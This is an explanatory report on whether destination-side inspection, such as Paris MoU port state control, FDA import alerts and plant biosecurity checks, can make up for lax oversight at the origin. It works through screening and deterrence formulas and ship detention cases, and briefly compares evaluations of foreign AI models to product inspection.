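# How well destination-side inspection compensates for lax regulation at the origin: ships, food, drugs, products and AI models

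## What is destination-side inspection?

Destination-side inspection means that a country checks the foreign ships and products it receives, either at the border or later on the market. Governments have long inspected ships, food and medicines this way, and some have begun to test AI models developed by foreign companies. The practice matters most when the country of origin supervises its ships or products poorly.

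The cargo ship *Olga S*, for example, is registered in Tanzania, which makes Tanzania its flag state, the country responsible for its condition. On 9 January 2026 inspectors in Rotterdam detained it, meaning that it could not leave until the owner fixed serious defects. This was its third detention within 36 months in the region of the Paris MoU, an agreement under which 28 European and North Atlantic maritime authorities coordinate their port inspections (Russia has been suspended since 2022). The ship then lost access to every port and anchorage in the region for 12 months, except for emergencies and repairs, according to the Paris MoU's *M/V "OLGA S"* (2026).

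Inspectors in the Italian port of Chioggia had already detained the *Olga S* in October 2024. The ban that followed ended on 21 August 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Ban of M/V "OLGA S"* (2025), less than five months before the Rotterdam case. At Chioggia the ship flew the flag of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to a trade-press report, Inspenet's *MV "OLGA S" loses access to Paris MoU ports after third detention*. The ship therefore had two flag states in about fifteen months, and neither seems to have kept it up to standard.

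Other Tanzanian ships do badly too. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* records 205 inspections of ships under that flag between 2023 and 2025, of which 59 (29%) ended in detention, against an average of about 4% for all flags in the region. Inspectors pick ships partly by risk, which probably makes the Tanzanian fleet look worse than it is, though hardly by enough to explain a sevenfold gap. Only Cameroon had a worse record. One of its ships, the *Wave*, received a three-month ban after a detention in Romania in February 2026 (Paris MoU, *M/V "WAVE"*, 2026).

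In Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors did a job that Tanzania should have done. A port can stop a bad ship on the day it arrives, but it is much less clear whether such checks can make up for years of missing supervision. The same doubt applies to imported food, drugs, manufactured goods and AI models.

### Oversight at the origin

Origin oversight is the supervision something receives in the country where it is made, registered or developed. Ships are a slightly odd case because their legal origin is the country where they are registered (the flag state), not the country where they were built. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *IMO legal framework* explains this by the legal assumption that a ship is a sort of floating portion of its flag state's territory.

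The flag state has extensive duties under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Özçayir (2008) sets out in *The Use Of Port State Control In Maritime Industry*. It must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, ensure that officers and crew have suitable qualifications, and investigate reports from other countries that it has lost control of a ship. Port inspectors, by contrast, see one ship on one visit. The European Union (2009), in its directive on these checks in its ports, notes that such an inspection is not a survey and that the inspector's form does not certify a ship as seaworthy.

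Özçayir, a maritime lawyer, concludes that port inspection is "not, and can never be, a substitute" for a flag state that does its job. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency under which states agree the shipping conventions, sounds more hopeful. Its *Port State Control* calls these inspections a backup to the flag state, a "second line of defence", and adds that experience has shown they can be extremely effective. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Özçayir's claim is largely about responsibility, which stays with the flag state however many ships other countries inspect. How much harm inspections prevent is a separate factual question, and the amount could be large.

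In this report, origin oversight is lax when it falls short of the destination's own standard. For ships, the two standards are nearly the same on paper. By Özçayir's figures, states with about 99% of the world's tonnage had joined SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, by the end of 2008. But some governments ratify the conventions and do little to enforce them, and some shipowners seek out those governments. EMSA describes such "flags of convenience" as registers that offer lower taxes and minimal regulation. Most other goods have no rules shared by so many countries, so a country may enforce its own rules faithfully and still look lax to an importing country with stricter ones.

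### Why states check on arrival

A government that distrusts a foreign regulator cannot give orders in another country's shipyards, drug factories or computer laboratories, but it can control who and what enters its own territory. Under the law of the sea, for example, a state may investigate a foreign ship for illegal discharges on the high seas when the ship is "voluntarily within a port", in the words of the convention quoted by the IMO. Inspecting foreign ships on this basis is called port state control, which the Paris MoU (2026) describes as a means of enforcement for cases in which both the owner and the flag state have failed.

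Control over entry gives a country real power over ships, but that power can end when they leave port. Özçayir gives the example of the *San Marco*, a bulk carrier built in 1968. In May 1993 the Canadian Coast Guard detained it in Vancouver for serious defects in its structure, fire-fighting systems and life-saving equipment. Bureau Veritas, its classification society (a private body that surveys ships and certifies their condition), withdrew its approval when the owner would not make immediate repairs. The owner went to another society, the Hellenic Register, which found the ship in good condition that same month and issued clean certificates. Canada had no legal power to compel repairs on the spot, and it released the ship a month later on condition that it left under tow with nobody aboard.

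Soon after the *San Marco* was towed out of Canadian waters, someone cut the towline and a helicopter put a crew on board. The ship went back to carrying cargo without being repaired. In November 1993, off the South African coast, it lost pieces of hull plating measuring 14 by 7 metres from both sides of its forward hold, along with all the cargo in that hold. South African officials detained it in Cape Town, and it was eventually auctioned for scrap.

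Özçayir concludes that a power to demand repairs before departure would have kept the ship out of trade. That seems right. The law of the sea convention, which came into force in 1994, addresses the problem Canada faced by letting a port state release an unseaworthy ship that threatens the marine environment only as far as the nearest suitable repair yard. But such a rule would not have changed the ship's certificates, which came from a body that Canada did not supervise. A port with less careful inspectors might have accepted them as accurate.

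Drug regulators cannot inspect a foreign factory at the port, as they could a ship, so they use their control over the border to gain access to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a standing order, last revised in September 2026, for border staff to detain drugs from foreign plants that refuse an FDA inspection. The refusal is reason enough, so staff do not have to open or test the shipment. WATTAgNet's *FDA publishes new import alert category* reports that an earlier FDA order extended this approach beyond drugs, to any product from a company that would not let the agency see its plant. These orders give the FDA no authority over the plants themselves, so a manufacturer that does not need American customers can still refuse inspection and sell elsewhere.

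### Screening and deterrence

A check on arrival can reduce harm in two ways, and much of the evidence on inspections is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

Screening lowers harm by finding and stopping individual defective items. When an airport security officer finds a knife in a bag and takes it away, the flight is safer even if no passenger packs differently as a result. The effect of screening depends on how many items inspectors check and how often they notice defects.

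Deterrence lowers harm because producers expect to be caught and so comply in advance. On a tram system without ticket barriers, for example, inspectors check only a small share of passengers, but most people buy a ticket because a fine costs far more than the fare. Inspection therefore influences even passengers who are never checked. This effect depends on the penalty and on whether people believe it will be imposed, and it disappears for anyone who can easily take another route or does not mind the fine.

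The treatment of the *Olga S* involved both screening and deterrence. The detention in Rotterdam was screening, because it stopped a particular ship with particular defects from sailing. The 12-month ban also keeps that ship away, but it is partly meant to make other owners consider the consequences of a third detention. Judging by this one ship, the ban after Chioggia did not deter, since the ship was in trouble again within months of returning. But this does not show much about deterrence, because owners who repaired their ships for fear of a ban do not appear in any list of detentions.

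A rising detention rate is also hard to interpret. Inspectors in the Paris MoU region detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 3.86% in 2023. The Paris MoU worries that ships are getting worse, but inspectors may also be choosing their targets better or being stricter. A rate of zero could mean either that deterrence worked perfectly or that inspectors noticed nothing.

### The product, the process and the regulator

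Destination countries can check the finished product, how it was made, or the foreign authority that was supposed to supervise its production.

Most people think of inspection as examining the product itself. In September 2025 the Italian Coast Guard boarded the *Tanais Dream*, a Belize-flagged bulk carrier, when it reached Naples. The Maritime Executive's *Italian Coast Guard Detains Bulker for Hygiene and Crew Welfare Issues* (2025) lists insects in the galley and food stores, leaks in the engine room, too few provisions for the next voyage, and a cook without the required certificates. Nearly all of this was visible to anyone who went aboard. Product inspection works well for faults of that kind, but poorly for faults that are rare, invisible, or apparent only in use. For example, a laboratory that tests ten tablets from a shipment would almost certainly miss contamination that affects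 one tablet in a hundred thousand.

That weakness is the main reason for inspecting the process, meaning the factory, its records and its working methods. Poor practice at a plant casts doubt on everything it makes, including batches that no one will ever test. Among the FDA's border orders, one from July 2026 detains drugs because of laboratory results, while one from October 2026 detains drugs from firms that have not met the agency's rules on good manufacturing practice, whatever a test of the tablets might show. The drawback is that inspectors need to get into the plant, which takes either consent or, as with the order on plants that refuse, a threat to close the market. Where a visit is impractical, the agency may assess the plant remotely, a practice the FDA (2026) mentions alongside its inspections.

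Judging the regulator means asking whether the other country's supervision is good enough to rely on. The formal version is equivalence, a finding by an importing country that another country's oversight gives the same protection as its own. The Paris MoU uses a looser version when it sorts flag states into white, grey and black lists by their ships' detention records. A single judgement covers thousands of ships or shipments, which saves effort but misses the differences among them. Of the 205 inspections of Tanzanian ships, 146 ended without a detention. Norway is near the top of the white list, but inspectors still detained its ships 23 times in three years.

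In practice inspectors mix these. A port inspector normally starts with the ship's certificates, which were clean in the case of the *San Marco*. At that stage the inspector is relying on the flag state, or on a classification society acting for it, and inspects the ship in more detail only if there are clear grounds for doubt.

### AI models as foreign products

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers, billions or more, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

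Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers, where users send requests over the internet and receive only the replies. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, and a government can order the developer to stop serving its territory. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". People can copy it, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. There is no obvious point at which to check such a model at the border, because no shipment arrives and the first download may come minutes after publication.

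A model evaluation is a structured test in which researchers give a model tasks and score what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. In the terms used for ships and drugs, an evaluation is an inspection of the product. An inspection of the process would examine how the company trained the model, what it tested along the way and how well it guards the weights. A foreign government again needs the company's cooperation, or some leverage over it, to do that.

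As in other fields, whether oversight of AI is lax depends on who is judging it. Most foreign models in the EU are American, and a model that meets every American requirement may still fall short of European ones. For the United States, the foreign models in question are Chinese. A government might closely supervise what chatbots say about politics but not check whether they help people hack into computers. A country worried mainly about hacking would consider that oversight lax, even if the developer found it strict.

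A company can also use a new AI model internally for months, to write its software or help with its research, before offering it to customers, and may never release it. In a rough parallel from shipping, the Paris MoU warns of possibly substandard vessels that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so its inspectors have no occasion to board them.

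## When could checks at the border replace rules at the source?

In principle, border checks can replace oversight at the origin, but only if inspectors can detect the defect and the producer loses more by getting caught than it saves by cutting corners. Two short formulas, one for screening and one for deterrence, express these conditions exactly. Economists have studied these conditions closely for plant pests, which arrive accidentally on imported goods.

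### How much screening stops

Suppose that a share q of arriving goods is defective. Inspectors check a share p of arrivals at random (the coverage), and when they check a defective item they notice the defect with probability d (the detection rate). They therefore stop a share pd of the defects. The defects that still enter, as a share of all arrivals, come to

q(1 − pd)

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 shipments are defective, coverage is 2% and the detection rate is 50%. Inspectors open 2,000 shipments, about 100 of them defective, and notice the defect in 50. The other 4,950 defective shipments, or 99%, reach buyers. With twice as many inspectors, 98% would still reach buyers.

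The same calculation shows when screening could replace oversight at the origin. If good oversight would have prevented 90% of defects, screening matches it only when pd is at least 0.9. Inspectors would have to check, say, 95% of arrivals and notice 95% of the defects in them.

Few border checks come close to replacing rules at the source, and low coverage is not always the main reason. *Harnessing enforcement leverage at the border to minimize biological risk* (Springborn, Lindsay and Epanchin-Niell, 2016) models US inspections of imported live plants with figures from the Department of Agriculture. A sample from an infested shipment has a 95% chance of containing the pest, and an inspector has a 40% chance of spotting it there, so the chance that an inspection detects it, d, is 38%. The model assumes that inspectors can check 69% of shipments, which is very high coverage, but about 74%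 of infested shipments still get through. Checking every shipment would still let in 62% of them.

Screening works better on things that come back. A crate of plants crosses the border once, but a ship can be inspected at each port it visits, giving inspectors repeated chances to find an unrepaired fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for repeated audits of companies that hold personal data. An auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 safeguards, and recognises a deficient one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit. Over three annual audits the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. This assumes that the audits are independent, which is not the case when an inspector's method cannot reveal a certain fault and so misses it on every visit.

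The paper concludes that raising the detection rate or choosing targets better is better than adding auditors. This conclusion rests on cost, because automated checks are cheap to run. In the paper's example, perfect detection would raise an audit's chance of success only from 32% to 40%, while examining all 20 safeguards would raise it to 80%.

### Faults that rarely show

For some faults the detection rate depends on how often the fault appears in use. If it appears in a share r of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

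1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in a fraction r of uses, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − r)^n. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, so about nine in ten testers would report a clean result. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30,000 tests. In a product used a million times a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

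The formula can also overstate how well testing finds faults, because it assumes that tests resemble ordinary use. If a fault appears only in conditions that the laboratory does not reproduce, r is zero in the laboratory and no number of tests will reveal it.

### When compliance pays

The theory of deterrence that economists use goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement in which the government chooses how much to spend on catching offenders and how heavily to punish them. Offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. A producer abroad can make the same calculation. It saves the cost of complying, c, if it ships defective goods, and with probability pd it suffers a loss, L, which includes the rejected goods, any fine and the sales it misses afterwards. Compliance pays when

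p · d · L ≥ c

In the table, complying costs the producer 2,000 per shipment.

| Coverage (p) | Detection rate (d) | Loss if caught (L) | Expected loss (pdL) | Does compliance pay? | Defects stopped by screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50,000 | 4,000 | Yes | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 50,000 | 1,000 | No | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 50,000 | 500 | No | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 250,000 | 2,500 | Yes | 1% |
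| 10% | 80% | 15,000 | 1,200 | No | 8% |

With coverage of 10% and a loss of 50,000 from getting caught, a producer complies if inspectors detect 80% of defects and cheats if they detect 20%, with a break-even point of 40%. Low coverage can be enough if the loss is large. If getting caught costs 250,000, checks that directly stop only 1% of defects can still make compliance worthwhile for every producer with the same compliance costs. Coverage figures alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an inspection regime works.

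The formula produces an all-or-nothing response because it gives every producer the same costs. Real producers' costs differ, so compliance rises gradually as inspection tightens. Costs also change over time. In food, cheating often means replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheap, unapproved one, and the temptation grows when the expensive ingredient's price rises. Pouliot (2012) models this link between economic conditions and the risk of adulterated imports. An inspection rate that deterred cheating one year may therefore fail to deter it the next.

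The loss must also fall on whoever can prevent the defect. In Starbird and Amanor-Boadu's *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?* (2006), how strongly inspection motivates suppliers depends on its accuracy, the costs of failing it or causing illness, and how much of those costs suppliers bear. If an importer absorbs the cost of a rejected shipment and cannot trace it to a farm, the farmer's L is close to zero.

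Becker's approach treats the chance of getting caught as something the government sets. In practice, inspectors also respond to producers. Inspection games, the branch of game theory that studies this, grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a simple case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors need to check 5% of trips. This is the deterrence condition with perfect detection.

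But if every passenger paid, the checks would cost money and bring in nothing, and the operator would want to cut them. The game therefore settles where some passengers still dodge the fare. An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to a rule in advance. In Avenhaus's arms control model, where inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, some cheating persists until the inspector credibly announces how strict the tests will be, which gives the inspected state a reason to comply. A border agency that publicly fixes its inspection rule and keeps to it when violations become rare should deter more than one that then moves its staff elsewhere.

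### Targeting by past record

An agency with a fixed number of inspectors can also concentrate them on producers that have failed before. The economist Winston Harrington published the standard model of this in 1988 to explain why American firms often complied with environmental law despite weak enforcement. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance.

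In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their records. It inspects firms with bad records more often and fines them more heavily. A firm that fails an inspection moves to the bad group or stays there, and a firm in the bad group that passes has some chance of moving back.

The earlier example shows why this helps. With a detection rate of 20% and uniform coverage of 10%, the expected loss was 1,000 and nobody complied. Now suppose a quarter of shipments come from producers on a watch list, and inspectors check 25% of those and 5% of the rest. Overall coverage is still 10%. Producers on the list face an expected loss of 2,500 and comply, while the others face 500 and still do not. Compliance rises from zero to a quarter of shipments with no extra staff.

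Choosing the quarter based on the record, rather than at random, adds two incentives. Producers on the list have a reason to pass inspections, because passing gets them off it. Producers off the list have a reason to avoid failing, but only if being listed itself brings burdens such as delays, fees or higher fines. Harrington called the combined effect "enforcement leverage".

Springborn and colleagues estimated what the idea would do for US plant imports. In their best policy, inspectors check every shipment from exporters with poor records, who send 57% of all shipments, and 28% of shipments from other exporters. With the same inspection budget, the share of shipments that are infested and get in falls from 8.28% to 6.66%, or by about a fifth. Most of this gain probably came from better screening rather than from exporters cleaning their plants to avoid inspection. In the model, exporters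 with high cleaning costs sent nearly all the infested plants and stayed in the heavily inspected group under either policy, so the gain among them came from heavier inspection. Exporters who could clean cheaply did respond to the incentive, but they had few pests to begin with.

Two papers give further reasons for caution about leverage. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs, and may not hold otherwise. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had volunteers play firms moving between the two groups. Compliance shifted less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the difference.

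Targeting inspections by past record probably suits some goods much better than others. Rossiter and Hester, in *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*, studied the Australian version, which by November 2016 covered 21 categories of plant products such as green coffee beans and almonds. They conclude that it works best where a one-off investment can make consignments cleaner at reasonable cost, and where inspection or failure is expensive for the importer.

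### Where border checks fail

If inspectors cannot see a defect at all, d is zero in both formulas. Everything with that defect then enters, and the expected loss from cheating is zero. Higher coverage or heavier fines make no difference, so the remaining option is to inspect the process.

The formulas also omit harm done before arrival. A factory may poison a river while making flawless goods, an unsafe ship may sink before it reaches port, and a company may misuse an AI model that it never releases. The importing country can penalise such conduct only if it learns of it, and the goods may not reveal it.

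Diversion weakens deterrence even for visible defects, because producers can choose the cheapest route. The producer described earlier has compliance costs of 2,000 and faces an expected loss of 4,000 at a strict port. If another port checks only 2% of arrivals with the same 80% detection rate, the expected loss there is 800. Even with 500 of extra freight, the expected cost of shipping defective goods through the lax port is 1,300, which is less than the cost of complying. Raising the strict port's coverage from 10% to 50% would not change this producer's behaviour.

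Ameden, Cash and Zilberman (2007), in *Invasive Species Management*, model this problem with firms that choose their port of entry. When one port tightens its inspections, some high-risk firms are likely to stop exporting and others to move to a port with weaker inspections. Low-risk firms are likely to stay for the cheaper transport but ship less. Even a uniform increase in inspections across all ports can lead firms to switch ports if the extra effort finds more pests at some ports than at others. The same reasoning applies between countries, except that a diverted product then harms another country's consumers.

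Lastly, the producer has to bear the loss. A government can always take the shipment, but it often cannot collect a fine from a firm with no assets in the country. If the most it can take away is worth 15,000, the expected loss in the last row of the table is 1,200, and even good inspections do not make compliance profitable. A firm that can return under a new name has even less to lose. Fernandez and Sheriff (2010), in *Optimal Border Policies for Invasive Species under Asymmetric Information*, suggest requiring a deposit that the exporter forfeits if inspectors find a pest. Countries can also make it harder for violators to resume exporting. Mexico has required Canadian seed potato exporters whose shipments carried a parasitic worm to show that they were free of it before shipping again.

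The penalties can be large. In the simplest case that Fernandez and Sheriff consider, where the regulator knows every exporter's costs, the best penalty is the damage from an undetected pest multiplied by (1 − i)/i, where i is the chance that inspectors find it. If they find 8% of pests, the penalty should be 11.5 times the damage, on top of the lost shipment. If they find 1%, it should be 99 times the damage, which few exporters could pay. Very high penalties also give firms more reason to hide defects, a point that Ameden and colleagues take from a 1990 paper by the economist Arun Malik.

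### Substitutes or complements?

Border checks and origin rules can be either substitutes or complements. Economists call two policies substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Border checks and rules at the source are substitutes if inspection only screens out defective goods. The chance that a random inspection finds a defect is proportional to the share of goods that are defective, so when a foreign regulator halves that share, each border inspection becomes half as useful. Lax oversight abroad should therefore call for more inspection on arrival. Beghin, Disdier and Marette reach a similar conclusion for shrimp sold in the United States, where their model favours tighter inspection of foreign producers.

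*Avoiding invasives* (McAusland and Costello, 2004) models a country that can both inspect imports and tax them. As the share of infected goods rises, the best level of inspection first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. At that point inspectors would throw away so much that consumers do better if the country accepts everything and charges a tax to cover the expected damage. The cut-off is 1 − k/D, where k is the cost of producing an item and D is the damage an infected one does. If an item costs 40 to make and an infected one does damage of 100, inspection stops being worthwhile once 60% of items are infected. The model seems a poor guide to dangerous drugs, because the cut-off approaches 100% when D is very large, and a high enough tax ends the trade.

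McAusland and Costello also give the clearest case in which border policy could fully replace a rule at the source. They let foreign firms pay to clean their goods before export. If the importing country sets one tax and one inspection rate for the whole industry, firms clean too little, because each pays for its cleaning while the importing country gets the benefit. If the tax and inspection rate depend on each firm's own infection rate, every firm cleans as much as a planner looking after both countries would want. This requires the importing country to know each firm's infection rate, and real records are often less detailed. In the American plant data that Springborn and colleagues used, an "exporter" is a country paired with a type of plant, so careful and careless growers can share a record.

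Tighter inspection can even reduce care at the origin. In Ameden and colleagues' model, more inspection acts like a lower price, so firms ship less. If the cost of treating goods before export rises steeply with volume, shipping less makes treatment cheaper per unit and firms do more of it. If treatment mainly requires a large initial outlay, firms do less of it because they have fewer units to spread the cost over. This seems to conflict with Rossiter and Hester's view that one-off investments suit inspection based on an importer's record. The results probably differ because Rossiter and Hester's importer earns fewer inspections by investing, while firms in Ameden's model face the same inspection rate whatever their record.

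A regulator that doesn't know exporters' costs has a reason to combine border inspection with help at the source. Fernandez and Sheriff compare inspection with such help, such as the training that US specialists have given Costa Rican exporters of the ornamental plant *Dracaena*. They assume this help costs so much that a regulator who knew each exporter's costs would not offer any. When only the exporters know their costs, the regulator should still offer it, because an exporter with low cleaning costs can pass itself off as one with high costs and keep the difference. That difference shrinks as the importing country does more of the work itself.

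Preclearance is a halfway arrangement in which the importing country's inspectors examine goods before they leave the exporting country, as American and Canadian inspectors do with Dutch tulip bulbs. Olson (2006), whose trade model includes both preclearance and border enforcement, notes that preclearance reduces an exporter's loss when inspectors reject a product. This helps honest exporters, but it also lowers L, so preclearance may need a higher detection rate than a check on arrival to deter violations equally well.

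Oversight at the origin most clearly complements border inspection when it changes what a producer can expect to gain or lose by cheating. Suppose a foreign regulator doesn't punish bad producers but makes them keep accurate production records that border inspectors can read. If this raises the detection rate from 20% to 50%, the expected loss in the example rises from 1,000 to 2,500, and a producer that had been cheating now has reason to comply.

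## How are foreign ships inspected in port?

Ships already carry records of this kind: certificates that they meet the international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. The flag state is responsible for these certificates but often delegates the work to a private company, called a recognized organization. The company surveys the ship and issues certificates on the flag state's behalf, according to *Foreign flagged ships detained in the UK during February 2024* (2024), a British government notice. Many recognized organizations are classification societies, like the two that disagreed about the *San Marco*. The port state only checks whether the ship matches its papers.

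The reliability of a ship's certificates depends heavily on who issued them. In 2025, inspectors in the Paris MoU region recorded 53,064 certificates from DNV, a large Norwegian classification society, and held it responsible for 10 defects serious enough to justify a detention. For the bodies that the Paris MoU groups as "other", they recorded 742 certificates and 70 such defects. But inspectors held a certifying body responsible in only about 100 of that year's 688 detentions. Most of the defects in the other detentions probably developed after the last survey.

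### Sharing the work between ports

A ship that visits three neighbouring countries in a week has little need for three inspections. In January 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris MoU, a voluntary agreement to coordinate inspections. The EU later based its directive on the agreement's main ideas, which the Council of the EU lists as sharing the inspection burden, targeting ships by risk, harmonising inspections and sharing results.

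Each country at first aimed to inspect 25% of the ships that visited it. Since 2011, the countries have aimed to inspect every ship that visits the region, at intervals that depend on the ship's risk, according to *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a notice from the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer, to its shipowner members.

Eight other regional agreements follow the same pattern, covering the Asia-Pacific (the Tokyo MOU), the Black Sea, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Gulf, and West and Central Africa. The United States belongs to none of them, and its Coast Guard inspects foreign ships instead. The Tokyo MOU, which dates from 1993, has 22 full members. Two of them, Panama and the Marshall Islands, also run some of the world's largest ship registers.

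### One ship, from risk score to ban

The *Sheksna*, a small cargo ship built in 1994, has a Russian operator and flies the flag of Cameroon. Its third detention in 24 months, in the Italian port of Savona, led to a ban, according to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds.

Before any inspector goes aboard, a shared database gives each ship a risk score. The UK P&I Club sets out the points as follows.

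| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list, rated medium-to-high risk or worse | 2 |
| Flag on the black list, rated medium risk | 1 |
| Recognized organization with a low or very low rating | 1 |
| Operating company with a low or very low rating | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

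A ship with 5 points or more is high risk. The *Sheksna* would have had 4 before it reached Savona, based on its age, its two earlier detentions and Cameroon's present rating. A low rating for either its operator or its recognized organization would have made it high risk.

The points for ship type seem to reflect how much damage a ship could do rather than how likely it is to have defects. General cargo ships like the *Sheksna* get no points, yet inspectors detained them in 6.78% of inspections in 2025, compared with 2.68% for oil tankers and 1.40% for gas carriers.

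The score sets the interval between inspections. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship can be inspected five to six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Once that window closes, inspection becomes mandatory. Sufficiently serious events can trigger an extra inspection at any time. Ports can plan inspections because EU countries share information on expected arrivals, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023).

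The inspector reads the certificates, looks over areas such as the bridge, living quarters, galley, holds and engine room, and checks that the crew has fixed any faults from the last inspection. The Paris MoU's *Types of Inspection* calls this an initial inspection. If it gives "clear grounds" to believe the ship falls short, such as a missing certificate, the inspector does a more detailed inspection, examining the suspect areas in depth and some others at random. High-risk ships, as well as tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, may also face an expanded inspection, which covers a set list of items for each type of ship.

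Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency and say what the ship must do about it. Most ships with deficiencies sail on time. In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 inspections and detained the ship in 688 of them, or about one in 14. They found 32 deficiencies on the *Sheksna*, 19 of which were grounds for detention, and the ship spent 32 days in Savona.

A ship whose flag is on the black list is banned from the region after a third detention within 36 months. The first ban lasts three months, as with the *Sheksna*, and the second lasts 12 months, as with the *Olga S*. The third lasts 24 months. Maritime Professional's *Third Strike, Mansour Is Out* (2014) describes a third ban from 2014.

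Ships can also be banned for breaking the terms of their release. Romania let the Tanzanian-flagged *Amir 1* leave Constanța in April 2026 to go to a repair yard in Turkey, but it never called there, according to the Paris MoU's *M/V "AMIR 1"* (2026). A 42-year-old freighter was banned for the same reason that autumn, The Maritime Executive's *Aging Freighter Banned From European Ports for Skipping Yard Date* (2026) reports. Such cases made up 11 of the 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, and repeated detentions made up 33. A ban does not get the ship repaired, but it makes it more expensive, at least in Europe, to do what the *San Marco* did and leave under tow, then return to trade.

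### How a flag earns its ships fewer inspections

A low-risk ship can go four to seven times as long between inspections as a high-risk one. A ship qualifies as low-risk only if its operator and recognized organization have high ratings and no inspection in the past 36 months found more than five deficiencies, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. Its flag must also be on the white list, and the IMO must have audited the flag state's maritime administration.

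The audit examines how well a government carries out its duties under the shipping conventions, so it is the nearest thing in this system to inspecting the regulator. But the Paris MoU asks only for evidence that a flag state has been audited, whatever the result. All 40 flags currently on the white list meet this condition, so it excludes none of them, and only detention records distinguish one flag from another.

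This resembles Harrington's model, with three groups instead of two. It also has the same weakness as the American plant data, because careful and careless owners share a record. An owner who keeps a ship in perfect order under Cameroon's flag cannot reach the low-risk category without changing flag. Small registers can also be excluded, because the lists include only flags with at least 30 inspections over three years. Kuwait has had its audit, and its ships had no detentions between 2023 and 2025, but they were inspected only 26 times.

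### The white, grey and black lists

The Paris MoU sorts flags with a statistical test on three years of inspections. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits on the number of detentions are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

The Paris MoU treats 7% as the tolerable detention rate, so a flag at exactly that rate should expect 0.07N detentions in N inspections. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by chance. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets each limit so that a flag at exactly 7% would cross it by chance only about one time in 20. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag above the upper limit goes on the black list, one below the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

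For Norway, with 1,742 inspections, 0.07N is about 122 and the standard deviation is about 10.6, which gives limits of 104 and 140.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 104 | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 9 | 22 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

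Norway and Cameroon are easy cases, but the other two show that the test can give odd results. Panama is on the white list although its ships have a higher detention rate (5.9%) than South Korea's (4.1%). South Korea misses the list because it had 9 detentions and its exact limit is 8.6. Its 219 inspections are too few to rule out a true rate of 7%, while Panama's 5,731 are enough to do so.

The more basic problem is the 7% benchmark, because the average detention rate in the region has not exceeded 4.27% in the past ten years. The test shows only that white-list flags have detention rates significantly below 7%, although the Paris MoU describes them as significantly better than average. Panama is worse than average, and its ships can still qualify for the longest inspection interval. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

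The Paris MoU also grades flags on the black list by an excess factor. It raises the tolerable rate from 7% in steps of three percentage points and repeats the test until the flag no longer fails. Cameroon's factor is 7.14, which means the tolerable rate would have to be about 25% for its record to pass. Only Cameroon, Tanzania and the Comoros have factors above 4, which counts as very high risk.

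### What a detention rate measures

Inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 60% of them. There were 19 bans, up from 10 in 2020. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections, with deficiencies in 23,230 of them and 1,255 detentions (3.53%). These inspections covered 19,980 ships, about 66% of those that visited the region. That share is far higher than for most imported goods, although it counts ships inspected at least once in the year, not port calls.

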